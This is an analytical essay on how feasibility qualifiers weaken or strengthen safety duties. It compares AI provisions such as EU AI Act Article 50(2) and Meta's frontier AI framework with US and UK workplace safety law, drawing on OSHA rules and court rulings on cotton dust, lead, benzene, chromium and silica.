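# Feasibility qualifiers and the real strength of AI safety commitments

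## What a feasibility qualifier does to a safety duty

Laws and company policies on AI safety often require developers to take a precaution only as far as it is feasible, practicable, reasonable or appropriate. These feasibility qualifiers limit a duty to what can be done, or to what can be done at an acceptable cost. Much of what lawyers know about them comes from workplace safety law, where employers, unions and regulators have argued over their meaning since at least the 1940s.

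Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a form that software can read and make it detectable as AI-made. This duty has no feasibility qualifier, but the next sentence adds one to the quality of the marking. Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems* gives the consolidated text, under which the technical solutions must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible", with allowance for the type of content, the cost and the state of the art (the level of technical capability accepted as good practice at a given time). On this wording, a provider whose watermark disappears when an image is cropped could try to argue that a more robust mark was not feasible, but a provider that leaves its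 images unmarked cannot plead infeasibility.

The other text, version 1.1 of the *Frontier AI Framework* (Meta, 2025), is a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks. In it, Meta promised to protect models against hacking and theft "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". The phrase covers only the "critical" tier, meaning models that would uniquely enable a step towards catastrophe. Meta promised security protections for the tier below without this qualifier, so the wording is firmer where the danger is smaller. The policy's successor, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, keeps the phrase in the same tier.

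### The parts of a qualified duty

To judge how strong a qualified duty is, a reader needs to know six things: the result it requires, the qualifier, who applies the qualifier, who bears the burden of proof (and so loses when the evidence is unclear), the date on which feasibility is judged, and the residual duty. The residual duty is what the firm must still do if the main safeguard is infeasible.

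In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which writes and enforces US workplace safety rules, issued a standard limiting workers' exposure to cotton dust, which causes byssinosis, or brown lung disease. A 1981 Supreme Court ruling, reproduced by FindLaw, describes the standard. In yarn manufacturing, the permissible exposure limit (PEL), the highest concentration that OSHA allows in workplace air, was 200 micrograms per cubic metre, averaged over eight hours. Mills had four years to meet this limit through engineering controls, such as ventilation, and work practices, such as special ways of sweeping floors, except to the extent that an employer could establish that these were infeasible. In the meantime, employers had to supply respirators. A worker who could not wear one had a right to move to a less dusty job at the same pay, if one was available.

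The table compares this standard with the two AI clauses. Its entries on burden and date for Article 50(2) draw on the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which do not bind the courts.

| Part | Cotton dust standard | AI Act, Article 50(2) | Meta's critical tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required result | Dust at or below the PEL | Marked, detectable output; effective, interoperable, robust and reliable solutions | Protections that prevent theft of or tampering with the model |
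| Qualifier | Exception for infeasible controls | Technical feasibility, with regard to cost and state of the art; applies to quality only | Technical feasibility and commercial practicability |
| Who applies it | OSHA, then a review commission and the courts | The provider, then public authorities and the courts | Meta |
| Burden of proof | Employer | Provider | None in the clause |
| Date | Four years allowed for compliance | From 2 August 2026 (2 December for older systems), and continuously after that | None in the clause |
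| Residual duty | Respirators and job transfers | The marking itself | In 2025, a halt to development until adequate mitigations exist; in the successor, development only at "acceptable" risk |

The gaps in the last column probably weaken Meta's promise more than the word "commercially" does. The clause doesn't require Meta to show an outsider that a protection was impracticable, or to reconsider that judgment a year later. The successor policy names the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk as the people in charge of the access controls, but both work for the company that would pay for the protection.

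### Where the qualifier sits

A feasibility qualifier can appear in a regulator's power to write rules, in the firm's own duty, or in a defence to a fixed rule. The same word has a different effect in each.

Section 6(b)(5) of the US Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, which appears in OSHA's *Occupational Safety and Health Standards*, governs how the Secretary of Labor sets limits for toxic materials. The Secretary, who acts through OSHA, must choose the standard that best ensures, "to the extent feasible," that no employee suffers material impairment of health, even after a working lifetime of exposure. Congress addressed the qualifier to the Secretary, who gives the mill owner a numerical limit.

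British law puts the qualifier in the firm's own duty. Section 2(1) of the UK Parliament's *Health and Safety at Work etc Act 1974* requires every employer to ensure the health, safety and welfare of its employees "so far as is reasonably practicable". The duty sets no numerical standard, so each employer works out what the words require, and a court may later disagree. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, points out that the phrase qualifies the duty rather than providing a defence, so an employer who did everything reasonably practicable has not breached it. Both AI clauses belong in this group.

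With an infeasibility defence, the rule applies in full, and an employer that broke it argues that compliance was not feasible. The exception in the cotton dust standard works much like this. Congress also created the temporary variance, which lets an employer formally ask for relief in advance. The employer must establish that it cannot comply by the effective date because staff, equipment or building work is unavailable, that it is taking all available steps to protect its workers, and that it has an effective programme for complying as quickly as practicable. The order lasts a year at most, and the employer can renew it only twice. The variance gives the employer more time, but requires a dated plan that employees can read and contest at a hearing.

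### How OSHA makes and enforces a rule

OSHA first publishes a proposed rule, sometimes after consulting an advisory committee. The public has at least 30 days to comment, and anyone who objects can request a hearing. OSHA then issues the rule or announces that it will not. Anyone the rule may harm has 60 days to challenge it in a federal court of appeals, and the rule stays in force during the challenge unless the court orders otherwise. The judges must accept OSHA's findings if "substantial evidence" in the record supports them, so OSHA must show that the rule is feasible for it to survive a challenge.

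The cotton dust rule took 18 months from proposal to publication, during which OSHA held 14 days of hearings and compiled a record of about 105,000 pages. For yarn manufacturing, industry wanted a limit of 500 micrograms per cubic meter of air, and the textile workers' union wanted 100. OSHA chose 200. It estimated that a quarter of yarn workers would have some degree of byssinosis at 500, against 13% at 200, and it rejected 100 as beyond the industry's technological capabilities. It allowed 750 for weaving, partly because dust controls there might not be feasible even with massive spending.

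All this happened before any mill had to comply. Enforcement afterwards is comparatively simple. Inspectors visit, sample the air, and issue citations with a proposed penalty and a deadline for fixing the problem. The employer can contest a citation before an independent review commission and then in court. But OSHA can show that a mill is over the limit with an air sample, without having to establish what the textile industry can afford.

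Article 50(2) sets no fixed figure comparable to the 200 micrograms. How robust a watermark must be depends on the medium, the cost and the state of the art, so the provider has to decide what is required for each system and revisit that decision when the tools improve. An authority that suspects a breach must first work out what was feasible.

This arrangement has an advantage, because fixed numerical limits become outdated. *OSHA's Feasibility Policy* (2016), a note in the *Harvard Law Review*, describes how OSHA set a limit for hexavalent chromium, an industrial metal compound, in 1971 to prevent nasal irritation. Standards bodies and regulators had recognised the substance as a carcinogen by the late 1980s, but OSHA did not lower the limit until 2006. A duty whose feasibility qualifier is applied in every decision can become stricter without new rulemaking. It can also become weaker,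 since a firm can decide with each new product that the safeguard is not feasible, and there may be no measurement, such as an air sample, to prove it wrong.

### Ranking the qualifiers

If the same neutral judge applied each form to the same facts, the usual order from strict to loose would be roughly this:

1. An absolute duty requires the result. Failure is a breach even if nobody could have succeeded.
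2. "Feasible", in American workplace law, requires whatever is "capable of being done", up to the point where the cost would threaten the existence or competitive structure of the industry.
3. "Reasonably practicable" requires a safeguard unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.
4. Reasonable care, the standard in negligence law, requires the precautions that a reasonable firm would take in the circumstances. Cost and risk count about equally.
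5. "Appropriate" leaves the yardstick itself to whoever applies the word.
6. "Best efforts" requires trying. A firm that tries hard and fails has complied.
7. A competitor-contingent commitment is a promise whose force depends on what rival developers do. It can lapse although the safeguard remains perfectly feasible.

The upper half of the list has better legal support than the lower half. HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* treats "absolute", "practicable" and "reasonably practicable" as distinct legal tests. Plain "practicable" belongs near "feasible" because the employer must act regardless of cost, though only within current knowledge and invention. The strength of the lower terms depends heavily on context, and a court could well read "best efforts" as more demanding than "appropriate". Article 50(2) does not fit any single place on the list because it uses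 the language of feasibility but also takes the cost of implementation into account.

### A worked example

A hypothetical industry has annual revenue of $5 billion and annual profit of $500 million. Four safeguards are under discussion. Safeguard A costs $1 million a year and averts $3 million of harm. B costs $4 million and averts $2 million. C costs $30 million and averts $2 million. D does not yet exist.

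Cost-benefit analysis requires a safeguard only if its benefits are worth at least its costs, so only A passes.

To define "reasonably practicable", HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of the regulator's view, treats a measure as not worth doing if its cost divided by its benefit exceeds a "disproportion factor". HSE mentions a factor of 3 as a rule-of-thumb ceiling for risks to workers. At that factor, B is now compulsory because its ratio is 2. C has a ratio of 15 and would fail even at the factor of 10 that HSE gives for high risks to the public.

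An OSHA-style feasibility test compares compliance costs with the industry's revenue and profit instead of using the ratio. *OSHA's Feasibility Policy* explains that OSHA presumes a limit is economically feasible if compliance costs less than 1% of the industry's revenue and less than 10% of its profit. Both thresholds here are $50 million. A, B and C together cost $35 million, so the industry must adopt all three, as long as the technology works in most operations most of the time.

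D falls under technology-forcing rules, which require more than firms now achieve so that they must develop or spread better technology. American courts let OSHA rely on a technology that somebody has conceived, if it is "reasonably capable of experimental refinement and distribution within the standard's deadlines". An OSHA rule may require D if it is a working prototype, but not if it is only a hope. On the European Commission's reading, Article 50(2) does not require D at all, because providers need not use solutions that nobody has yet developed.

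| Test | Safeguards required | Annual cost | Harm averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-benefit analysis | A | $1 million | $3 million |
| Gross disproportion, factor 3 | A, B | $5 million | $5 million |
| OSHA-style feasibility | A, B, C | $35 million | $7 million |
| Technology-forcing rule | A, B, C, perhaps D | Unknown | Unknown |

Critics of feasibility tests attack the step from B to C, where the industry spends another $30 million to avert $2 million of harm. But the same test can also demand too little, as the law professors Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner have warned. A further safeguard, E, might cost $600 million a year and avert $2 billion of harm. Cost-benefit analysis and the gross-disproportion test would both require E. The feasibility test may well not, because E would cost more than the industry's whole profit and might destroy the industry. The feasibility test depends on what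 an industry can afford, so it is strict about small harms in rich industries and can be lax about enormous harms that are expensive to prevent.

The ranking can also reverse when the burden of proof shifts. Suppose the only evidence on B is a trial at one plant. OSHA has to show that the industry in general can adopt B, and *OSHA's Feasibility Policy* argues that such thin data limit the agency to rules close to common practice, so its rule would probably not require B. In Britain, section 40 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* makes the accused prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. Once prosecutors have shown that workers were at risk, an employer whose only evidence is that trial may lose. In that case "reasonably practicable" requires B even though the stricter term, "feasible", does not.

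Changing who judges compliance can have as large an effect. A jury that applies reasonable care after an accident may decide that any sensible firm would have paid for B. But a firm that applies "feasible" to its own budget may stop at A, and if nobody else has the right to check its decision, the duty requires no more than A.

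## Technological feasibility in American workplace law

American courts interpret "feasible" in the Occupational Safety and Health Act as covering both economic and technological feasibility. Economic feasibility depends on what an industry can afford, and technological feasibility depends on whether existing or foreseeable technology can achieve the required level of safety. According to *OSHA's Feasibility Policy*, technology was the tighter constraint in four major OSHA rules on toxic substances from 1992 to 2016.

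### The test from the lead case

The test comes from *United Steelworkers of America v. Marshall* (1980), decided by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington that hears many challenges to agency rules. In 1978 OSHA had cut the limit for airborne lead from 200 micrograms per cubic metre to 50, half the figure it had proposed three years earlier. Firms had between one and ten years, depending on the industry, to meet the limit through engineering controls and work practices alone. Until then their workers would wear respirators. The lead industry argued that OSHA had not shown that firms could comply.

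Congress had given the judges little guidance beyond the words "to the extent feasible", so they based their test on earlier rulings and OSHA's explanation of the rule. OSHA must show a "reasonable possibility" that the typical firm will be able to meet the limit in most of its operations. The technology may already be in use or only conceived, as long as it could be ready by the deadline. OSHA doesn't have to prove that the technology will work or name the device that firms should buy. Under this test, the judges upheld the limit for lead smelters but told OSHA to reconsider feasibility in a number of other industries.

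If OSHA shows that a standard is technologically feasible, courts presume that the industry can comply, and a firm that wants relief must rebut the presumption. Earlier OSHA standards required employers to use only "feasible" controls, and it is hard to see how such a rule could ever be infeasible. The court answered that OSHA still needs evidence of feasibility because the presumption burdens firms. A firm can't simply declare that controls are infeasible. It has to try to comply, up to the limits of current technical knowledge and its own finances.

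The lead standard had dropped the word "feasible" from its compliance paragraph. Industry read the omission as creating an absolute duty, which OSHA would have to prove feasible in every workplace. The judges disagreed, partly because OSHA's lawyer assured them the agency would never enforce an impossible standard. They interpreted the paragraph to mean much the same as those in earlier standards. OSHA's *Occupational Exposure to Lead* (1981) then amended the wording to fit the ruling. Deleting a feasibility qualifier from a rule may therefore change little if the statute authorizing the rule still has one.

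### Why a rule may demand what no firm achieves

The court called the statute "technology-forcing", as earlier courts had, including one that upheld OSHA's limit on vinyl chloride. OSHA may set limits "never attained anywhere" if it gives industry a reasonable time and has substantial evidence that firms acting vigorously and in good faith can develop the technology.

Conditions in the smelters show why the judges went this far. Smelting companies had responded to high lead levels by handing out respirators, and had neglected basic measures such as vacuum sweeping and exhaust ventilation. In sintering, a furnace step that drives sulphur out of the ore, OSHA's consultants found no plant with a lead level below 1,000 micrograms, and one plant had 14,000. If "feasible" had meant what firms were already achieving, the limit would have reflected the companies' neglect of these measures.

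Predictions about new technology can be wrong. The judges accepted that risk because firms could seek temporary variances, raise a defence in enforcement proceedings, or use respirators if all other measures were insufficient. They also expected OSHA to show that new equipment would cut exposure significantly even if it missed the target, so that firms would not spend heavily for nothing.

### A laboratory process and a single plant

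In the lead case, the court had to assess two kinds of thin evidence. The first concerned a safeguard that existed only in a laboratory. Frank Block of the US Bureau of Mines described a way to recover lead from ore concentrate in closed, wet equipment, which would eliminate sintering and smelting and most of the dust they produce. OSHA had evidence that engineers could build a pilot plant in three to four years and that the process could be established in the industry within ten.

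The D.C. Circuit accepted Block's laboratory process as part of the case for feasibility, and called the ten-year deadline perhaps the most important factor in OSHA's favour. The case also relied on Melvin First of the Harvard School of Public Health, who testified that enclosures and exhaust ventilation, which firms could already buy, would make almost any lead operation safe. It is doubtful that the laboratory process would have been enough without his testimony. Under a one-year deadline, the process could not have supported feasibility at all, because the pilot plant alone needed three years.

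The other kind of evidence was a safeguard at a single firm. In lead refining, the best-performing plant had consistently kept airborne lead between 50 and 100 micrograms per cubic meter, not quite meeting the new limit. The evidence on other refining technology was in doubt, and OSHA based its finding on this plant. The judges held that near-compliance at one plant can by itself be substantial evidence.

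The judges were similarly lenient about smelters that recycle scrap, mostly old batteries. OSHA relied on a process that Svend Bergsoe, a Danish smelter owner, had developed for his own works. It had brought one plant "well below" 100 micrograms, though there was no proof that it had reached 50. Industry objected that Bergsoe had a commercial interest in the process and that it was useless for smelters producing under 20,000 tons a year. Existing plants could convert only with great difficulty, so most would have to rebuild. The judges replied that nobody had challenged Bergsoe's evidence and that small smelters had other ways to comply.

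If an AI statute used "feasible" and courts read it this way, one developer's working safeguard could support a rule for all its rivals. The small number of frontier developers would not be an obstacle, because the primary smelting industry had only four companies. A safeguard that had worked only on small research models could support a rule with a distant deadline, given credible testimony on how to scale it up, but probably not one that took effect within months.

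### Most operations, most of the time

In a second leading ruling, in 1991, the same court shortened its test for feasibility to whether firms can meet the limit "in most operations most of the time". The D.C. Circuit's *North America's Building Trades Unions v. Occupational Safety & Health Administration* (2017) shows how much that test protects a rule. The case concerned OSHA's 2016 limit on silica, a dust from sand, rock and concrete that scars the lungs. OSHA had lowered the limit to 50 micrograms, from 100 in general industry and 250 in construction, and found the new limit feasible in 87 of 90 job categories in general industry and 19 of 23 construction tasks.

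Foundries objected that silica levels vary unpredictably, so a firm would have to aim far below the limit of 50 micrograms per cubic meter to be sure of never exceeding it. The judges said that feasibility depends on routine exposure and doesn't require such certainty. OSHA had over 1,000 samples from nearly 100 foundries to show what was routine, and it had promised flexible enforcement when levels rose unexpectedly. An industry that wants to defeat a rule therefore has to show that the typical firm will fail to comply in most of its work, not just in some hard cases.

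Hydraulic fracturing, which uses large amounts of sand to extract oil and gas, was a harder case. The vast majority of firms were over the limit, and the industry said there was no evidence that any control could bring them under it. The judges held that the challenge would fail even if sufficient controls did not yet exist. OSHA had given the industry five years to comply. It cited equipment vendors, an industry expert who described the previous five years' progress, and an inventor who had needed only three years to develop a silica control.

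### What OSHA does with the power

OSHA has seldom required this much of firms. *OSHA's Feasibility Policy* surveys the agency's rules on cadmium, butadiene, hexavalent chromium and silica, and finds that in practice it treats a limit as feasible if firms can reach it with controls that are "commonly known, readily available" and already in some use in the industries concerned. This is mostly because of how OSHA gathers evidence. It visits worksites and surveys firms, which it can't do for plants that haven't been built, and the experts it consults base their opinions on existing practices.

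The lowest feasible limit probably lies below the lowest limit that OSHA can prove feasible. A union that sues for a stricter rule also has difficulty proving feasibility, because it has no better access to the missing evidence than OSHA does.

| Substance and year of rule | Old limit | New limit | Expected deaths per 1,000 workers at the new limit, over 45 years | Stricter option that OSHA declined |
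|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cadmium, 1992 | 100 µg/m³ (fumes), 200 µg/m³ (dust) | 5 µg/m³ | 3 to 15 | Anything below 5 µg/m³ |
| Butadiene, 1996 | 1,000 parts per million | 1 part per million | 1.3 to 8.1 | 0.2 parts per million, which unions wanted |
| Hexavalent chromium, 2006 | 52 µg/m³ | 5 µg/m³ | 10 to 45 | 1 µg/m³, OSHA's own proposal |
| Silica, 2016 | 100 µg/m³ (250 in construction) | 50 µg/m³ | 44, from lung disease other than cancer | 25 µg/m³ |

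The new limits were far stricter than the old ones, but every figure in the fourth column is still above the one-in-a-thousand risk of death that the Supreme Court has suggested can count as significant. OSHA called the remaining risk "clearly significant" for both butadiene and chromium. It never explained why it stopped at 1 part per million for butadiene, although it said it was pleased that an industry and labour agreement had recommended the same limit.

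In these four rules, OSHA did not use its power to make whole industries develop new technology, even though significant risks remained. The fracturing deadline in the silica rule is an exception, but it covered only one industry, and the rest of the rule mostly required what firms could already do. The evidence from these four rules is not enough to prove that lower limits were achievable.

### Chromium and the choice of what to count

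Hexavalent chromium gets into the air during metal plating, pigment-making and some welding. OSHA estimated 10 to 45 lung cancer deaths per 1,000 workers at 5 micrograms, and 2.1 to 9.1 cancers at 1 microgram. It still set the limit at 5 because it could not show that 1 was feasible in operations employing 312,169 of the 558,431 exposed workers, or 56%. The consumer group Public Citizen and the steelworkers' union sued for the lower limit.

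The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, rejected the challenge to the limit. Judge Rendell's opinion (2009) in *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. United States Department of Labor* shows how much depended on the way OSHA grouped workers. Welders made up 270,000 of the 312,169 workers OSHA counted in operations that could not meet the lower limit. The challengers said that only some 67,000 of these welders, who did one common type of welding on stainless steel, should be counted, which would reduce the total to 107,380, or 19%. OSHA answered that welders switch between tasks during a shift and work side by side, so employers could not separate the high exposures from the low ones. The court accepted this argument and the conclusion that 1 microgram was infeasible for welding as a whole.

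The pigment, catalyst and dye makers accounted for only 469 of the workers counted, but their case shows that a technology that works in some plants may not be enough to establish feasibility. Enclosures with ventilation could generally reduce the level in their air to 1 microgram. Firms said the ventilation would remove too much powdered product and that some older plants had no room for the enclosures. OSHA decided that it could not prove feasibility, and the court let that decision stand. Under the lead case, OSHA may base a rule on promising technology, but a court will not necessarily require it to.

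OSHA also admitted that some industries could have met a lower limit. It set a limit of 5 for everyone because separate limits would need separate evidence, would delay the rule, and would be hard to apply to a worker exposed in several ways on the same day. The looser limit therefore also covered about 246,000 workers outside the operations that OSHA had found problematic. OSHA chose only between 1 and 5 because nobody had sent it data or recommendations on any limit in between. A limit of 3 might have been feasible for every industry.

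Rendell upheld these choices partly on the basis of *Chevron* deference, the doctrine that courts should accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court abandoned *Chevron* in 2024, so a court facing the question now would have to decide for itself whether "to the extent feasible" permits one limit for industries with very different abilities.

### The respirator puzzle

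OSHA's standards rank respirators, masks that filter the air a worker breathes, last among safeguards, after engineering controls and work practices, but require them wherever the other measures fall short. OSHA acknowledged that its cadmium rule "inevitably" put a substantial number of workers in respirators full time. But OSHA doesn't count respirators when it decides how low an exposure limit can feasibly go. A limit that a plant could meet with good ventilation and respirators can therefore count as technologically infeasible.

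The exclusion affected the silica rule. OSHA estimated that a limit of 25 micrograms instead of 50 would have prevented another 295 deaths a year, but it rejected the lower limit because too many operations would have needed respirators.

OSHA has good reasons to dislike respirators. They interfere with vision, hearing and movement, strain breathing and fit some faces badly. They also shift the burden of protection from the employer to the worker. Rendell also argued that if a limit counted as feasible whenever most workers could meet it without respirators, an employer could keep 49% of the workforce in them and have no duty to clean the air further.

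*OSHA's Feasibility Policy* replies convincingly that OSHA could count respirators when it sets the exposure limit and still require employers to clean the air as far as they can before handing out respirators. The cadmium rule already did this for the dirtiest processes. The note proposes a "risk-risk" rule, under which OSHA would count respirators if the deaths they avert outweigh the harm from wearing them. This would at least require OSHA to estimate that harm, which it did not do for silica.

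It is also unclear how much respirator use OSHA will accept. With a chromium limit of 5 micrograms, 3.5% of exposed employees would need respirators, and with a limit of 1 microgram, 9.5% would. The note criticizes OSHA for never explaining why it accepted the first figure but not the second. Ten years later OSHA accepted 13% for silica in construction, and industry accused it of inconsistency. The D.C. Circuit found none, because OSHA had told the Third Circuit that the overall 9.5% played no part in its chromium finding. OSHA had relied instead on the affected groups, where almost a third or more of the workers would have needed respirators. This answers part of the note's criticism, but the cutoff for each group remains unexplained.

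A regulator that applied "feasible" to AI would have to make a similar choice. If it counted only changes to the model itself, it might find that no developer could feasibly achieve a given level of protection against misuse, even though a developer could achieve it immediately by restricting who may use the model. Developers and users would have reasons to resist such restrictions, as workers do with masks, but those reasons concern cost and convenience more than technical possibility.

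### Separate limits for the hardest processes

Some processes cannot meet the main limit through engineering and work practices alone. A single limit that these processes could meet would loosen the requirement for every other industry. OSHA therefore sets a higher limit for the air around such a process, called a separate engineering control air limit (SECAL). The employer must reduce contamination in the air to the SECAL, then supply respirators so that nobody breathes more than the main limit allows.

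The cadmium rule set SECALs of 15 or 50 micrograms for high-exposure processes, compared with a main limit of 5. The chromium rule has a similar exception for painting aircraft and large aircraft parts, which are too big for the enclosed, ventilated rooms used for small parts. Employers must reduce chromium in the air to 25 micrograms if feasible, and provide respirators to bring workers' exposure down to the main limit.

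The lead case had already held that firms must install whatever controls are feasible in operations that cannot meet the limit, and use them to reduce exposure as far as possible. A SECAL turns that duty into a numerical limit, so an inspector can check compliance by sampling the air. An AI rule could copy this by setting a weaker, measurable requirement for systems that cannot meet the main one, together with a fallback such as human review.

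OSHA still has to look at each industry before deciding which ones need a separate engineering control air limit (SECAL). In 1994 the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, sent part of the cadmium rule back to the agency. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Color Pigments Mfrs. Ass'n v. OSHA*, the judges wanted OSHA to examine specifically whether dry colour formulators, which make powdered colourings, could meet the limit or might need a SECAL.

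### The rule for 428 substances

Two years earlier, the same court had reviewed a rule that OSHA issued without making any such inquiries. Most American exposure limits date from 1971, when Congress let OSHA adopt existing standards without hearings. Over the next 18 years, the agency issued only 24 rules for specific substances, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *AFL-CIO v. Occupational Safety and Health Administration* (1992). In 1989 it tried to catch up with a single rule that set limits for 428 substances. OSHA estimated that the rule would prevent 55,000 illnesses and 683 deaths a year.

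To assess feasibility, OSHA grouped industries into broad sectors by the first two digits of their statistical code and drew general conclusions about each sector, according to LSD.Law, a site that summarises cases for students. A sector can contain very different kinds of business, so a finding about the whole sector is weak evidence of whether a typical firm of any one kind can control a given chemical. Industry groups challenged the rule, as did the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, which thought some of the limits were too weak.

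The judges struck down the whole rule. They held that OSHA could put many substances in one rule, but that each limit had to "stand independently" on its own evidence (opinion reproduced by Justia). They criticised OSHA's account of the risks on the same ground. For vinyl bromide, a carcinogen, OSHA had chosen a limit that it expected to leave 40 extra deaths per 1,000 workers, and its only explanation was lack of time and resources. The chromium limit later survived, despite a comparable number of expected deaths, because OSHA had made a detailed finding that it could not go lower. An agency may leave a significant risk in place if removing it is infeasible, but a lack of time and resources does not count as infeasibility.

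The judges threw out hundreds of limits, including many that nobody had disputed. Margaret Seminario, who led the AFL-CIO's work on safety and health, told Multinational Monitor (1992) that their reasoning was "not incorrect" but the outcome was "extreme and unfortunate". She thought they should have left the unchallenged limits in force. OSHA had to set limits one substance at a time. Each health standard took more than six years on average between 1981 and 2010, and most of the agency's limits still date from 1971.

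## Economic feasibility and the bar on weighing costs against benefits

A safeguard that works may still cost more than an industry can pay, so OSHA must also show that a rule is economically feasible. It doesn't have to show that the rule's benefits justify its costs, a point the Supreme Court settled in the 1981 cotton dust case.

### Benzene and the threshold of significant risk

Benzene, an industrial chemical and a component of petrol, causes leukaemia. In 1978 OSHA cut the exposure limit from 10 parts per million to 1. It presumed that no exposure to a carcinogen was safe, and its policy was to set the lowest feasible limit without first deciding whether the existing risk was significant.

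The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck the limit down. According to the opinion on FindLaw, it held that Congress had not given OSHA "unbridled discretion" to create risk-free workplaces regardless of cost. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed that the limit was invalid in *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), but for a different reason. The lead opinion came from a plurality, the largest group on the winning side but not a majority of the Court. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2020), a free-market legal group, the plurality held that OSHA must first find a "significant risk" of material health impairment. The plurality relied on section 3(8) of the Act, which defines a standard as something "reasonably necessary or appropriate" to provide safe employment.

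A law journal comment, *The Significant Risk Test and OSHA's Attempts to Regulate Toxic Substances*, called the decision "a major setback" for OSHA. The agency dropped the automatic rule from its cancer policy, and the threshold soon affected other substances. In 1985 OSHA considered the dust in cottonseed oil mills. Medical experts agreed that its biological effects were similar to those of textile dust, and recommended medical checks for the workers. But according to a brief by the U.S. Department of Justice, OSHA decided it did not have enough evidence that the dust posed a significant risk and that lower limits would substantially reduce that risk.

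The threshold concerns only the size of the risk. In the benzene case, Justice Lewis Powell alone concluded that a standard's economic effects must also bear a reasonable relationship to its expected benefits.

### The cotton dust ruling

The textile industry asked the Court to adopt Powell's view. It argued that OSHA must show a reduction in risk that is significant in light of its cost, and it too relied on the words "reasonably necessary or appropriate". The industry said this would not require OSHA to put a dollar value on lives. The Secretary of Labor replied that nobody could meaningfully balance costs against benefits without doing so.

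In *American Textile Manufacturers Institute, Inc. v. Donovan* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the industry by five votes to three, with Justice Powell taking no part. Justice William Brennan's opinion relied on the words "to the extent feasible" in section 6(b)(5), using a dictionary definition of "feasible" as "capable of being done, executed, or effected". On this reading, Congress had already weighed costs against benefits. It had put workers' health above every consideration except those that make protecting it unachievable, and OSHA could not strike a different balance.

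Brennan also compared the Act with other statutes. A 1978 law on offshore drilling requires the safest technologies that are "economically feasible", except where the added benefits clearly do not justify the added costs. The exception would be unnecessary if "feasible" already implied a comparison of costs and benefits. Brennan argued that the industry's reading of section 3(8) would make the feasibility clause redundant. Under that reading, if a limit of 500 micrograms were feasible but cost-benefit analysis favoured 1,000, OSHA would always have to choose 1,000.

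The majority also found some support in the records of Congress. Senator Jacob Javits had added the qualifier because he feared the bill might otherwise require absolute safety. Supporters of the Act accepted that it would be expensive. Senator Ralph Yarborough said the subject was "people's lives, not the indifference of some cost accountants".

The ruling covers only toxic materials and harmful physical agents. It leaves open whether OSHA may or must weigh costs against benefits when it sets other safety standards or decides which hazards to regulate first. Some lower courts later allowed such weighing when they interpreted "feasible" in OSHA's noise rule. Brennan also noted that section 3(8) might prevent OSHA from insisting on five respirators if one protects a worker just as well.

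It is also debatable whether the Court banned cost-benefit analysis or only held that the Act doesn't require it. Justice William Rehnquist, in dissent, thought the opinion left OSHA free to do one. But Brennan wrote that a standard based on a different balance from Congress's would be inconsistent with the Act. The most natural reading is that OSHA may calculate costs and benefits but may not loosen a feasible limit because of the result.

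### Rehnquist's objection

Rehnquist, joined by Chief Justice Warren Burger, would have struck down the provision itself. He argued that Congress could have required, prohibited or permitted cost-benefit analysis, but that its members disagreed, so they wrote "to the extent feasible" to "mask a fundamental policy disagreement" and left the choice to the Secretary. In his view, the Constitution required elected legislators, not the Secretary, to decide how many statistical deaths to accept in order to save money.

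He also attacked the majority's definition. If "feasible" means only "capable of being done", he wrote, the clause merely tells the Secretary to do his duty. If it means technologically and economically feasible, he saw no basis in the text for excluding administrative or even political feasibility. The majority answered in a footnote that courts often deal with statutes with several possible readings.

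Rehnquist was right that the dictionary definition of "feasible" doesn't settle much. It is physically possible to install controls that would bankrupt every mill in the country, and the word alone doesn't indicate how far short of that OSHA must stop. Judges and the agency have since supplied a workable limit, but they did so case by case, which is what Rehnquist objected to. If the drafters of an AI law write "feasible" without defining it, they will leave the same work to regulators and courts.

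### How much an industry can bear

OSHA estimated that the cotton dust standard would cost $656.5 million. To show that the industry could afford this, it relied mainly on a study by a contractor, the Research Triangle Institute. The study examined a stricter version of the standard, which the institute expected to cost $2.7 billion. For yarn production, the institute put the annual cost at 1.9 cents per dollar of shipments and expected higher prices to reduce consumption of cotton yarn by 1.68%. If mills could not raise prices at all, one of the six yarn-making operations would have a negative return on investment and the other five would earn between 1.4% and 3.9%. The average return before the standard was 4.1%.

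The institute found no sign in its study of a serious threat to the industry as a whole. OSHA agreed but accepted that "some marginal employers may shut down rather than comply". The U.S. Supreme Court let this finding stand.

Justice Potter Stewart dissented because OSHA had no cost estimate for the standard it actually adopted. The agency had rejected the institute's figure as too high and used one from industry researchers. Their figure assumed looser limits for spinning and weaving, but OSHA thought it was too high even for those limits and so treated it as a reasonable estimate for the stricter ones. Stewart called this "unsupported speculation". His criticism of the arithmetic is hard to answer, but the majority made a good practical reply that OSHA could not be more precise because the industry had withheld detailed data, and that even a standard four times as expensive had seemed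 affordable. The mills eventually spent less than OSHA had forecast.

The Court took OSHA's findings to mean that the industry would "maintain long-term profitability and competitiveness", and expressly declined to decide whether a rule that threatened either could still be feasible. The appeals courts have therefore set the working limit, which is that a rule may ruin marginal firms but may not threaten the industry's existence or competitive structure. The D.C. Circuit wrote in 1974 that Congress did not appear to have intended to protect employees "by putting their employers out of business", and in the lead case it considered whether a standard threatened an industry's competitive stability.

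### The 1% and 10% screen

OSHA presumes that a rule is economically feasible if it costs less than 1% of revenue and 10% of profit, and uses this test to identify the rules that need closer study. A rule below both thresholds would raise prices by less than 1% if firms passed on the whole cost, and would leave them more than 90% of their profit if they could pass on none of it.

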